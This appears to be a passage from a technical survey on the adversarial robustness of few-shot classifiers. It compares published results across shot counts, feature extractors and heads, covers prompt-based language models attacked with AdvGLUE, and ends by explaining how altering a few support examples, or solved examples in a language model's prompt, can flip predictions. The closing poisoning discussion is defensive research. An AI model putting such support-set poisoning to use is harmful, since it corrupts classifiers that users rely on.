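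One undefended result allows a comparison between shot counts. Goldblum and colleagues tested MAML on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters that few-shot methods find much easier than photographs, and measured a robust accuracy of 68.46% with one example per class and 82.28% with five. The 5-shot model had a natural accuracy of 97.12%, so it lost about 15% of that under attack. The 1-shot model lost a larger share if its natural accuracy was above 81%, which is very likely on such an easy dataset. This supports the claim, although under MAML the additional examples changed the features as well as the head.

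### From one example per class to five

Adversarially trained models keep part of their accuracy at 8/255, so the effect of more examples is easier to see in them. Three groups have published natural and robust accuracy for such models at both one and five shots, using the same 20-step attack with a step size of 2/255.

Goldblum and colleagues meta-trained their models on attacked queries. Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, trained an extractor adversarially on the base classes, froze it, and fitted a head to unaltered support images. They compared an ordinary linear head with what they call a calibrated nearest-centroid head. The centroid head averages each support image's feature vector with the mean vectors of the two most similar base classes, then averages the results over the K images of the class. This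 is meant to correct a prototype that one untypical photograph has pulled away from the centre of its class. Dong and colleagues also froze an adversarially trained extractor, but used ordinary prototypes.

Each pair of accuracies in the table lists natural accuracy first, then robust accuracy. The relative drops are calculated from these pairs. CUB is a dataset of bird photographs in 200 classes. ResNet18, ResNet12 and Conv4-64 are extractor networks, and Conv4-64 is the smallest.

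| Source and model | Images | 1-shot accuracy | 1-shot drop | 5-shot accuracy | 5-shot drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldblum and colleagues, ProtoNet | miniImageNet | 33.31%, 17.69% | 46.9% | 52.04%, 27.99% | 46.2% |
| R2-D2 | miniImageNet | 37.91%, 20.59% | 45.7% | 57.87%, 31.52% | 45.5% |
| MetaOptNet | miniImageNet | 43.74%, 18.37% | 58.0% | 60.71%, 28.08% | 53.7% |
| R2-D2 | CIFAR-FS | 52.38%, 32.33% | 38.3% | 69.25%, 44.80% | 35.3% |
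| Subramanya and Pirsiavash, linear head, ResNet18 | miniImageNet | 42.63%, 19.56% | 54.1% | 61.35%, 30.63% | 50.1% |
| Centroid head, ResNet18 | miniImageNet | 44.98%, 21.38% | 52.5% | 61.30%, 33.41% | 45.5% |
| Linear head, ResNet18 | CUB | 51.93%, 27.24% | 47.5% | 69.83%, 37.06% | 46.9% |
| Centroid head, ResNet18 | CUB | 56.42%, 32.18% | 43.0% | 71.51%, 44.33% | 38.0% |
| Dong and colleagues, ResNet12 | miniImageNet | 45.81%, 35.18% | 23.2% | 64.60%, 50.71% | 21.5% |
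| ResNet12 | CIFAR-FS | 48.13%, 39.29% | 18.4% | 66.99%, 52.66% | 21.4% |
| Conv4-64 | miniImageNet | 35.38%, 28.37% | 19.8% | 50.93%, 37.95% | 25.5% |

Robust accuracy is always much higher with five examples per class than with one. For R2-D2 on miniImageNet, robust and natural accuracy both rise by 53%, and the attacker overturns about 45.5% of the correct answers of both the 1-shot and 5-shot classifiers. The 1-shot classifier is mostly just less accurate, though its robust accuracy alone would make it look far easier to fool.

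Dong and colleagues point out that meta-learning methods normally need separate training for one shot and for five, so in the R2-D2 comparison the extractor may differ as well as the number of examples. In Subramanya and Pirsiavash's experiments the extractor stays the same, because both heads use the same frozen network. Their main results cover 19 combinations of dataset, network, training method and head at both shot counts. In 18 of them, the relative drop is smaller at five shots, by at most about four percentage points for the linear head and by about five to eight for the centroid head. The exception is a linear head on a small network, where the drop goes from 37.6% to 38.2%. Differences of about a point are meaningless given the margins of error on the accuracies. The results match what the theory of estimation noise predicts, although the effect is modest.

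Dong and colleagues' results mostly show the opposite. They also used one extractor for both shot counts, and tested three networks on two datasets. In five of those six cases, the 5-shot classifier lost a larger share of its accuracy to PGD than the 1-shot classifier did. Under Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, which searches with a different loss, this happened in all six. Dong and colleagues' extractor differs from Subramanya and Pirsiavash's in its training loss and in an added module that tries to clean the features of attacked images. Either difference could explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested which one does.

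The size of the budget also affects the answer. Dong and colleagues attacked their ResNet12 model on miniImageNet at four budgets:

| Budget | 1-shot robust accuracy | 1-shot drop | 5-shot robust accuracy | 5-shot drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 40.70% | 11.2% | 57.12% | 11.6% |
| 8/255 | 35.18% | 23.2% | 50.71% | 21.5% |
| 12/255 | 31.89% | 30.4% | 47.39% | 26.6% |
| 16/255 | 28.05% | 38.8% | 42.43% | 34.3% |

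The number of examples makes no visible difference at 4/255, but at 16/255 the 5-shot classifier has an advantage of more than four points. The pattern is stronger for a robust variant of MAML in the same experiment. Its 1-shot model loses less than its 5-shot model at 4/255 (6% against 13%) but more at 16/255 (46% against 39%). In the Gaussian model, too, a classifier built from one example withstands small perturbations but fails under large ones. A study that tests only one perturbation budget could therefore find either that having fewer examples makes a classifier more fragile or that it doesn't.

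More examples can even make a classifier more fragile if the head uses them badly. Subramanya and Pirsiavash also tested distribution calibration, which estimates the spread of each new class using similar base classes, generates many artificial feature vectors from that estimate, and fits a classifier to them. In one version of the experiment, going from one shot to five raised natural accuracy from 43.72% to 58.04% but lowered robust accuracy slightly, from 14.18% to 13.97%. The relative drop from natural to robust accuracy therefore grew from 68% to 76%. Subramanya and Pirsiavash suspect that the head becomes biased towards the artificial points, which all represent unaltered images.

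### Against a constant answer

Relative drop doesn't adjust for the 20% accuracy that a constant answer would get in a 5-way task. The 1-shot models of Goldblum and colleagues had robust accuracies between 17.69% and 20.59% on miniImageNet, and those of Subramanya and Pirsiavash were between 17.44% and 23.04%. Under attack, these classifiers were therefore about as accurate as a constant answer.

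If we count only the accuracy above 20%, R2-D2 is much more fragile with one example per class than with five. It falls from 17.91 points to 0.59 with one example, a loss of 97%, and from 37.87 points to 11.52 with five, a loss of 70%. The ordinary relative drops, which count all of the accuracy, differ by no more than a fifth of a point.

Both measures are valid. The relative drop estimates how likely a correct answer is to flip under attack, which is closer to what researchers mean by fragility. The margin of accuracy above 20% is closer to what users care about, because it indicates whether the classifier is still useful. But subtracting 20 points is somewhat arbitrary, since robust accuracy can fall below 20%.

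### Language models with and without full training data

The most direct comparison between few-shot and data-rich classifiers comes from work on text. In *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, Nookala, Verma and colleagues (2023) started every classifier from the same pre-trained language model, ALBERT-xxlarge-v2. They trained one classifier on the full labelled data and others on 64 examples per class for each of six tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative and whether one sentence follows from another.

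Attacks on text change the wording, so no pixel budget applies. Nookala and colleagues used AdvGLUE, a published set of adversarial sentences from 14 attack methods, covering changes to words, changes to whole sentences and examples written by people. Human checkers had removed cases where the alteration spoiled the meaning.

They tested four few-shot methods:

- Classic fine-tuning puts an ordinary classification layer on top of the language model and trains everything on the few examples.
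- LM-BFF turns the task into filling a gap. The model reads a review followed by "It was" and a blank, and "great" or "terrible" in the blank stands for the label. The input also includes a solved example from each class.
- PET trains several models with differently worded prompts and combines their predictions.
- iPET repeats PET over several rounds and uses the models' own predictions to label additional, unlabelled text.

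The averages over the six tasks are as follows.

| Method | Accuracy on ordinary text | Accuracy on altered text | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full training data | 91.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% |
| Classic fine-tuning, few-shot | 66.2% | 50.9% | 23.1% |
| LM-BFF | 81.4% | 51.3% | 36.9% |
| PET | 78.6% | 57.2% | 27.2% |
| iPET | 80.8% | 58.1% | 28.1% |

Nookala and colleagues conclude that plain prompt-based few-shot learning is less robust than full training, but their results are thin support for a general claim. The average difference is 1.6 points. They write that LM-BFF did worse on four of the six tasks, but their table shows it losing a larger share of its accuracy than full training on only three: sentiment (42.4% against 30.4%), duplicate questions (42.3% against 38.7%) and a small inference task (24.7% against 15.7%). It lost a smaller share on the other three. The result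 for duplicate questions also reverses if accuracy is replaced with the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

LM-BFF also differs from the fully trained model in method, since LM-BFF fills gaps and the fully trained model has a classification layer. Classic few-shot fine-tuning is a better match for full training because the main difference between them is the amount of labelled data. The classic few-shot model lost far less accuracy under attack than the fully trained one, 23.1% against 35.3%, and it lost less on five of the six tasks. This is partly because it had learned so little. On the small inference task it got 56.9% right before any attack, where guessing between two answers would get about half, so it had little accuracy above chance to lose. It lost more than the fully trained model only on the sentiment task, 34.3% against 30.4%, and this was the task it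 had learned best, with 85.6% accuracy before attack.

Using several prompts or adding unlabelled text brought the average drop well below that of full training. PET lost a smaller share than full training on four tasks and iPET on five, though iPET's margin on one task was only 0.1 points. PET's result fits the idea that voting protects against weaknesses that the voters don't share. The unlabelled text may not explain all of iPET's improvement, because iPET trained on two samples of 64 labelled examples per class, while the other few-shot methods trained on one.

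Nookala and colleagues also varied the number of training examples for LM-BFF on two tasks, sentiment classification and inference between sentences. The drops below are calculated from their reported accuracies.

| Examples per class | Sentiment: ordinary, altered | Drop | Inference: ordinary, altered | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 92.6%, 56.5% | 39.0% | 69.1%, 49.1% | 28.9% |
| 32 | 93.2%, 55.3% | 40.7% | 75.2%, 49.9% | 33.6% |
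| 64 | 94.0%, 54.1% | 42.4% | 76.7%, 47.1% | 38.6% |
| 128 | 94.2%, 58.8% | 37.6% | 80.8%, 51.7% | 36.0% |
| 256 | 94.7%, 63.1% | 33.4% | 83.2%, 53.6% | 35.6% |

From 16 to 256 examples per class, the accuracy drop shrinks on the sentiment task but grows from 28.9% to 35.6% on the inference task, although Nookala and colleagues describe it as shrinking slightly on both. On both tasks the drop is largest at 64 examples per class, the number they chose for their main comparison. With 16 examples per class on the inference task, LM-BFF would have looked much less fragile than the fully trained model, whose drop was 42.3%. Accuracy on altered text varied by up to five points between runs with 16 examples, so exactly how the drop changes with more examples is uncertain.

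AdvGLUE is a fixed set of sentences, so its attacks weren't tailored to each model tested. An attacker with access to a model's weights might find larger or smaller differences between the methods. Nookala and colleagues used the fixed set because earlier research had found that over 90% of the text changes generated from a model's own gradients were invalid. They also cite two earlier studies which found that prompt-based few-shot models handle natural changes in the data, such as text from a new source, better than fully trained models do. Their results for LM-BFF suggest that this advantage doesn't extend to deliberate attacks.

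### Training sets of different sizes

Networks trained from scratch to classify images also show a drop that first grows and then shrinks as examples are added. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, trained undefended networks on nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). To train on more images than the datasets contain, they added images from a generative model. They measured the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack, which is 100% minus the relative drop.

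On all three datasets, this share fell and then rose as the training set grew. The rise began earliest for MNIST and latest for CIFAR-10, the most complex of the three. Sun and colleagues conjecture that a network learns a simple boundary from few examples, that more examples make the boundary more intricate and easier to exploit, and that only a very large number bring it close to the correct boundary. If so, adding data to a small training set could make a classifier both more accurate and more fragile.

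The later part of the rise may overstate the networks' robustness. With the largest training sets, the share of surviving images approached 100%, which would be remarkable for networks without a defence. Sun and colleagues found that the gradients had almost vanished by then because the networks had become extremely confident. PGD needs a usable gradient, so it can then fail even when harmful changes exist. The researchers argue that the robustness is real, since their networks contain no special mechanism to hide gradients. However, the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which depends less directly on the gradient of the original loss, began to fall only with larger training sets than PGD's did.

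Schmidt and colleagues used adversarial training in their subsampling experiments, so the results don't settle whether the early decline is real for ordinary training. Sun and colleagues' networks also had no pre-trained features, so their curves don't carry over directly to few-shot learning. Still, the curves are a reason to doubt that fragility falls steadily with every added example.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

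Later papers report accuracy at several shot counts, generally to show that a new method works with little data. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) uses 11 datasets to adapt models that connect images with text and train them against attacks. Its main score is 19.96% with one example per class, 24.78% with four and 30.11% with 16. That score is the harmonic mean of natural and robust accuracy and rises when either improves, so we can't tell from it whether the 1-shot models lose a larger share of their accuracy under attack.

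*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) concerns a related task, in which a system sees a few pictures of intact objects and must then spot damaged ones. It is scored by the chance that a damaged object gets a higher anomaly score than an intact one, so guessing gives 50%. Under a PGD attack at 8/255, the system scored 20.8%, 21.2% and 30.1% on three datasets when given one example. With eight examples, it scored about three or four points higher, at 23.5%, 24.4% and 34.1%, but still ranked most pairs the wrong way round.

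In this group, scarcity most clearly affects reliability. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (2024) repeated training with different samples and found that both natural and robust accuracy varied more between trials when there were fewer examples. Two users with one photograph per class may therefore get classifiers of very different robustness, even if 1-shot classifiers are no more fragile on average than 5-shot ones.

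### How a fair test would work

A fair test would vary K and hold everything else constant, especially the feature extractor, because changing it can easily have a much larger effect than adding a few examples. When Li and colleagues attacked undefended DN4 with the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.003, the relative drop was 59% with features from ordinary training on the base classes and 76% with features from meta-learning, at the same number of shots. In text, Nookala and colleagues found that LM-BFF lost 67% on the sentiment task with BERT-large and 37% with RoBERTa-large, a pre-trained model of similar size, using 64 examples per class for both.

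The two classifiers being compared must also have the same number of classes. Sun and colleagues found that networks became more vulnerable as the number of classes grew, so comparing a 5-way few-shot classifier with an ordinary classifier for ten or a thousand classes would favour the few-shot one.

miniImageNet has 600 images in each novel class, which is enough for such a test. An experimenter could reserve 100 per class as queries and draw support sets of 1, 5, 25, 100 and 500 per class from the rest, with each set containing the smaller ones. All of them would use the same frozen extractor and type of head. If the head has a setting that controls its flexibility, such as the penalty in ridge regression, the experimenter should choose it separately for each K on the validation classes, because a value that works well with five examples may work badly with 500.

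For an undefended extractor, the budgets would have to start well below 1/255, since DN4 lost most of its accuracy by 0.8/255. The attack would also need a step size that shrinks with the budget and enough steps to search properly. The smallest budget that changes the answer to each query is a better measure than accuracy at a fixed budget, which can get stuck at 0% or 100%. Repeating the test on an adversarially trained extractor would show whether the result holds at the budgets researchers normally use.

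A 1-shot classifier gets fewer queries right, and many of those it gets right are correct only by a small margin. Experimenters should therefore report the smallest attack budget that succeeds both for all the queries each classifier gets right and for only those that every classifier gets right. They should also report the spread over many support sets, because 1-shot classifiers differ so much from one another.

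If errors in the head make few-shot classifiers fragile, the typical smallest budget for a successful attack should grow with K, the number of examples per class, then level off once more examples barely change the head. If that budget is about the same at 500 examples per class as at one, the attacker must be exploiting something that the extra examples don't change.

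## Does the weakness come from the few examples or from the pre-trained features?

Most few-shot methods use the same fixed feature extractor regardless of the size of the support set, so the extractor is the most likely cause of any fragility that remains after adding examples. Many researchers attribute the fragility to the support set instead.

The best argument for blaming the few examples is that one photograph per class is a poor guide to where the class lies, so the boundary can end up very close to some queries, and a small change to the image then moves them across it. The best argument for blaming the features is that a change of a few brightness levels can grow as it passes through the extractor's layers and move the feature vector so far that even a perfectly placed boundary would be little help.

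### Feature shift and distance to the boundary

The two explanations are compatible, because the success of an attack depends on both lengths. Suppose a query of class 1 has the feature vector $z = f(x)$, and the two prototypes are $c_1$ and $c_2$. The distance from the query to the boundary is

$$m(x) = \frac{\lVert z-c_2\rVert^2-\lVert z-c_1\rVert^2}{2\lVert c_1-c_2\rVert}$$

A negative value means the classifier already misclassifies the query. With five classes, the same formula gives a distance for each wrong class, and only the smallest matters.

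The other length is the feature shift, the furthest that an attacker can move the feature vector within the perturbation budget:

$$s(x) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert$$

A permitted attack cannot change the classifier's answer if it shifts the query's features by less than their distance from the decision boundary. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) proved this for linear heads in general in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*. A larger shift can change the answer only if it moves the features far enough towards the boundary, so even a long shift parallel to the boundary leaves the answer the same.

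The number of support examples affects only the distance, as long as the extractor stays fixed. Let $V$ be the average squared distance between a class's feature vectors and their true centre. A prototype that averages $K$ independent examples has an expected squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert c-\mu\rVert^2 = \frac{V}{K}$$

where $\mu$ is the true centre. The typical error therefore shrinks with the square root of $K$. Five examples reduce it to about 45% of its 1-shot size, and 25 examples to 20%.

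### An example in two dimensions

Let the true centres of two classes be (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The ideal boundary is the vertical axis, and a query of the first class at (1.5, 1.5) lies 1.5 units from it. Suppose the single support example of the first class lands at (2, −1.5) and that of the second at (−2, 1.5). The boundary then tilts towards the query. The classifier still gets the query right, but the query is only 0.3 units from the boundary. If the errors in the estimated centres were smaller by a factor of $\sqrt5$, as they typically are with five examples per class, the distance would be about 0.95.

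The same tilt moves the boundary away from other queries, such as one at (1.5, −1.5):

| Prototypes | Distance of query (1.5, 1.5) | Distance of query (1.5, −1.5) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True centres | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One example per class | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Error smaller by $\sqrt5$ | 0.95 | 1.90 | 1.42 |

Suppose the attacker can push features in any direction. A shift of 0.2 flips neither query in any row. A shift of 1 flips the query at (1.5, 1.5) in both rows with estimated prototypes, but not with the true centres. A shift of 1.8 flips both queries with the true centres, but doesn't flip the query at (1.5, −1.5) when the prototypes are wrong. A shift of 2.5 flips both queries in every row. More examples make a difference only when the shift is about as long as the queries' distances to the boundary, and even then some queries are safer with the misplaced boundary.

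### How much distance more examples can add

On average the misplaced boundary is closer. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the two true centres. If the two prototypes have independent errors and the features have many dimensions, the average distance of a query to the boundary is roughly

$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2V/(K\Delta^2)}}$$

The first factor is the average distance with perfect prototypes, and the second is the share of that distance that remains with $K$ examples. When $V = \Delta^2$, the share is 58% with one example, 85% with five and 96% with 25. When the classes are much more spread out, with $V = 10\Delta^2$, the shares are 22%, 45% and 75%.

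Having few examples can therefore remove most of the average distance to the classifier's boundary when the extractor leaves the classes widely spread. But extra examples can never raise that average above $\Delta/2$. Even in the widely spread case, going from one example to an unlimited number increases it less than fivefold.

Nern and colleagues trained a small network to predict the orientation of simple drawn shapes. A PGD attack with a budget of 16/255 moved the network's features by 23.80 units on average, compared with 2.29 for an adversarially trained version. The two networks may scale their features differently, so the tenfold ratio is only a rough guide to how much easier the first would be to fool.

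### Fragile features with plenty of labelled data

A direct test of the feature explanation is to remove the scarcity of examples and see whether the fragility remains. Nern and colleagues did this with two adversarially trained extractors, one from CIFAR-100 and one from ImageNet. They fitted heads for three new tasks with thousands of labelled images per class: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene). They attacked with 20 steps of PGD, at 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 extractor and 1/255 for the ImageNet one. The table gives natural accuracy followed by robust accuracy, for a new head on the fixed extractor and for the whole network after retraining. The feature shift is the average for the fixed extractor.

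| Extractor | New task | Feature shift | Last layer only | All layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9%, 42.2% | 94.2%, 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84.0%, 56.2% | 95.1%, 40.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5%, 56.8% | 90.1%, 7.5% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.7 | 91.2%, 85.3% | 93.9%, 85.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4%, 15.8% | 98.6%, 38.4% |
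| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2%, 0.0% | 95.7%, 63.5% |

With the ImageNet extractor and a new last layer, natural accuracy is close to 90% on all three tasks, but robust accuracy falls from 85.3% to zero as the feature shift grows, though none of the new layers was short of training data. The large shifts probably come from enlarging tiny pictures to ImageNet size, which makes them very unlike the images the extractor learned from. Novel classes drawn from the same collection as the base classes are a smaller shift.

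The size of the feature shift doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy. With the CIFAR-100 extractor, attacks moved the features of Fashion-MNIST images about twice as far as those of CIFAR-10 images, yet the relative drop in accuracy was smaller (33% against 40%). Distances to the decision boundary presumably differed too. The guarantee is also conservative. Every image that met its condition was robust, but with the CIFAR-100 extractor only 13.4% of CIFAR-10 images met it, while 42.2% survived the attack.

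Nern and colleagues also proved that the average rise in loss under attack is at most a constant times the average feature shift times the size of the head's weights. Penalising large weights reduced the rise in loss from 0.74 to 0.46 on CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 extractor. This does not by itself show that the classifier is more robust, because halving every weight in a linear head reduces the rise in loss without changing any of its answers.

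The training method of the extractor matters even without adversarial training. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared eight ResNet-50 extractors, seven trained on ImageNet images without labels and one trained with labels. Three of the label-free extractors were versions of the same method, MoCo, that differ in their training procedure. On ImageNet, averaged over many attacks, the first version lost 71% of its accuracy, the second 52% and the third 46%. With linear heads fitted for other datasets on the frozen extractors, attacks cut average accuracy from 80.5% to 40.3% for the third MoCo and from 74.6% to 31.2% for the extractor trained with labels. In the few-shot results, going from one example per class to five usually changed the relative drop by less than ten points. The attacks differ, so the sizes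 are only loosely comparable.

Claims that ordinary pre-training can make features robust need careful checking. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) put small heads on frozen features from diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise, and found more robustness than in several alternatives. The method adds random noise to each query, which makes it hard for an attacker to compute useful gradients. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that a simple attack that averages over the noise could reduce one configuration's robust accuracy from the reported 46.0% to 17.3%. With the noise fixed, a linear head on diffusion features needed robust training to be competitive.

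### Theory of robustness transfer

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) gives a mathematical example of a classifier that is fragile even when labelled examples are not scarce. The images are mixtures of a few hidden features, and the classifier is a small network with a head on top. Pre-training sets the lower layer, and the head then learns a new task from unaltered data. In the analysis, the head minimises the expected loss rather than the loss on a sample, which is equivalent to having unlimited labelled data.

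When pre-training uses only unaltered images, some networks that do as well as possible in pre-training still produce a classifier head that isn't robust, though this doesn't show that ordinary training must find one of them. Adversarial pre-training can produce a "purified" network, in which each unit responds to a single hidden feature. The head then inherits the network's robustness, even though it is never trained on attacked images.

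The extractor can also affect how well a small support set works. *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations* (2021) studies linear features shared by many source tasks and one target task. Under its assumptions, adversarial training on the source tasks can produce a poor classifier for each of them but a better shared representation, which lowers the error on the target task. In the proof, the gain comes from adversarial training putting more weight on source tasks that are easy to classify. A robust extractor may therefore reduce the feature shift and also help the head place its boundary.

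### Retraining one layer or all of them

MAML uses a few support images to update every layer, so it can help show whether they reduce robustness by changing layers before the head. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein trained MAML on attacked queries for 5-shot miniImageNet, then trained a variant that updates only the last layer on the support set. The last-layer variant reached 25.15% robust accuracy, compared with 23.07% for ordinary MAML.

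This is modest support for keeping the features fixed. The last-layer variant got more queries right under attack because it started with higher natural accuracy, 40.06% against 33.45% for the variant that updated all the layers. It also lost a larger share of that accuracy under attack (37% against 31%). Updating all the layers therefore lowered accuracy with and without the attack, but didn't make correct answers easier to overturn.

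Nern and colleagues found a much larger effect, in both directions. With the CIFAR-100 extractor, retraining all the layers on CIFAR-10 raised the average feature shift from 0.98 to 8.93, and robust accuracy fell from 42.2% to 3.9%. With the ImageNet extractor, the fixed features were already unstable on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and retraining all the layers improved robust accuracy considerably. Freezing the extractor preserves robustness only if its features are stable on the new images. These tasks had far more labelled data than a support set, so a few steps of MAML would change the features much less.

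### Changing only the head

Undefended MetaOptNet had no robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, even though its support-vector head is designed to leave a wide gap between classes. If badly placed boundaries were the main problem, that gap should have given some protection. Instead, the attack shifted the features farther than any gap the head could produce. The head could still have an effect at smaller budgets.

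Once the features are robust, the choice of head makes a clear difference. Subramanya and Pirsiavash fitted a linear head, a calibrated-centroid head and a distribution-calibration head to the same adversarially trained ResNet18 extractor on miniImageNet. The distribution-calibration head is a logistic regression fitted to synthetic feature vectors.

| Head | 1-shot natural, robust | 5-shot natural, robust | 5-shot relative drop |
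| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, support examples only | 42.63%, 19.56% | 61.35%, 30.63% | 50% |
| Logistic regression on generated features | 44.73%, 15.29% | 59.78%, 19.49% | 67% |
| Calibrated centroids | 44.98%, 21.38% | 61.30%, 33.41% | 45% |

With five examples per class, using generated features lowered the classifier's robust accuracy by more than a third and its natural accuracy by less than two points. The extractor didn't change, so the loss must come from the head. The generated features were meant to make up for the scarcity of examples, but the head fitted to many artificial points was less robust than the one fitted to 25 real ones. This result therefore isn't evidence that scarcity causes fragility.

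Subramanya and Pirsiavash point out that adversarial training can't directly correct the bias towards unaltered images that they suspect in this head, because the generated points are feature vectors with no underlying images to attack. Such a bias could arise if the generated points lead the head to rely on directions in which unaltered images of a class hardly vary. Those directions separate the generated points well, but an attacker may be able to move features along them easily.

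The calibrated centroids are a better test of the scarcity explanation because they are designed to correct misplaced prototypes. If misplacement were the main reason for fragility, the correction should help most with one example per class, but it helped more with five. Compared with the linear head, it raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points at one shot and 2.8 at five. The gains were 6.2 and 7.5 points on CIFAR-FS, and 4.9 and 7.3 on CUB. Some of the benefit may come from other differences between the two heads, such as the centroid head scaling all feature vectors to the same length.

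Ridge regression was also more robust than a support-vector head in adversarially trained few-shot models. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether the extractor explained the difference by giving MetaOptNet, which uses the support-vector head, the same extractor design as R2-D2, which uses ridge regression. The gap remained, so they attribute it to the head rather than the extractor. On 5-shot miniImageNet, robust accuracy was 31.52% with the ridge head, 28.39% with prototypes and 24.68% with the support-vector head.

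That conclusion is a little too strong. Meta-learning trains the extractor through the head, so the three models share a network design but have different weights. Ridge regression may simply train a better extractor. Fitting all three heads to one frozen extractor, as Subramanya and Pirsiavash did with theirs, would show whether the head itself makes the difference.

The same problem affects a recent claim about distance-based heads. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, trained undefended ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with very small perturbations. Accuracy could collapse with an ordinary linear head but stayed high with a head that assigns each image to the nearest class centre. Wang attributes the difference to sensitivity, the percentage by which a feature shift changes a class's score. In high dimensions, a feature vector is usually close to perpendicular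 to a linear head's weight vectors, so the scores are small and a given shift changes them by a large percentage. On ImageNet, the angle between them averaged about 67° for the correct class and 90° for the others.

However, the prediction depends on which prototype is closer, so a small percentage change in distance can still flip it. If a query lies between two prototypes, 100 units from its own and 101 from the other, a shift of just over half a unit is enough, although each distance changes by only about half a percent. ProtoNet also uses squared distances, which makes it equivalent to a linear classifier, and it had no robustness to perturbations of 8/255. Wang trained each network together with its head, so the feature extractors may account for much of the difference in robustness.

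### Changing the features and the number of examples

A few studies come closer to separating the two causes. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* keeps the number of examples small and repairs the features, which come from a frozen pre-trained model. With only four pictures of intact objects and a defence that purifies attacked features, the system located damaged areas under attack about as well as adversarially trained systems that had full training sets. The shortage of examples was evidently not what made the undefended system so fragile at this task. On one of three datasets, the defence was weaker at deciding whether an object was damaged at all. An attack designed specifically against the defence also lowered scores by a further 5 to 10 points.

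In *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation*, Dong, Koniusz and colleagues varied both the extractor's training and the number of examples on CIFAR-FS. They trained one set of extractors by meta-learning with prototypes and the other by ordinary classification of all the base classes, with attacks included in both kinds of training. The relative drops below are calculated from their results at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks.

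| Network | Extractor training | 1-shot drop | 5-shot drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | Meta-learning | 38.2% | 33.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary classification | 32.1% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-34 | Meta-learning | 34.8% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary classification | 26.7% | 23.3% |

Going from one example to five reduces the drop by 3.4 to 5.9 points. Replacing meta-learning with ordinary classification reduces it by 6.1 to 8.1 points. The extractor's training therefore matters somewhat more here than the number of examples, although the number of examples might matter more in a comparison that used 25 or 100 per class.

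The extractor may achieve this partly by making the shortage of examples less harmful. When Dong and colleagues plotted the features, meta-learning often split a class into several clusters, some of which overlapped with another class, while ordinary classification produced more compact and separate classes. A single photograph from a compact class is close to the class centre, so it makes a better prototype than one from a scattered class. Compact classes also have a smaller $V$ in the formula for the average distance, which means a classifier gains less from additional examples.

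## What happens when the attacker alters the few labelled examples?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker altered a query and left the support set clean. Having few examples helps that attacker only through the errors it leaves in the decision boundary. It helps an attacker who can alter the support set far more directly, because each example makes up a large part of what defines its class.

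Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, explain how an attacker might get this access. Someone who can't find enough trusted images of a new class may take some from a source they don't trust. (The solved examples in a language model's prompt are open to the same kind of tampering.)

### One altered example among K

A ProtoNet prototype is the average of K feature vectors. If an attacker replaces one support image $x$ with an altered version $x'$ whose features lie a distance $r$ away, the prototype $c$ moves to $c'$, and

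$$\lVert c'-c\rVert = \frac{1}{K}\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert = \frac{r}{K}$$

A class prototype is the mean of the embeddings of that class's labelled examples. If an attacker shifts one of those embeddings by $r$, the prototype moves by the full $r$ when the class has one example, by a fifth of $r$ when it has five, and by 0.2% of $r$ when it has 500. The shift affects every later query, because the classifier compares each one with the same prototype.

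In the earlier example with five birds, the kestrel prototype was at (2, 0), the heron prototype at (0, 2) and a kestrel query at (1.2, 0.6). The query is 1 unit from the kestrel prototype and about 1.84 units from the heron one. Suppose the attacker can move the features of a kestrel photograph by 1.5 units, directly away from the query. With one photograph per class, the kestrel prototype ends up 2.5 units from the query, and the classifier labels the query a heron. With five photographs per class and the same starting prototypes, altering one moves the kestrel prototype by only 0.3 units, and the label is still correct. To change the label, the attacker would have to alter three photographs out of five, or 282 out of 500.

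The attacker must alter about 56% of the labelled examples at any K. Having few examples therefore helps an attacker who can slip in one or two bad images, but not one who controls a fixed share of the data.

The argument also holds only if $r$ is limited. A perturbation budget limits it by restricting how far the features can shift. If the attacker can replace an example with any image, that one example could move a plain average a long way, even when $K$ is large.

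### Support poisoning

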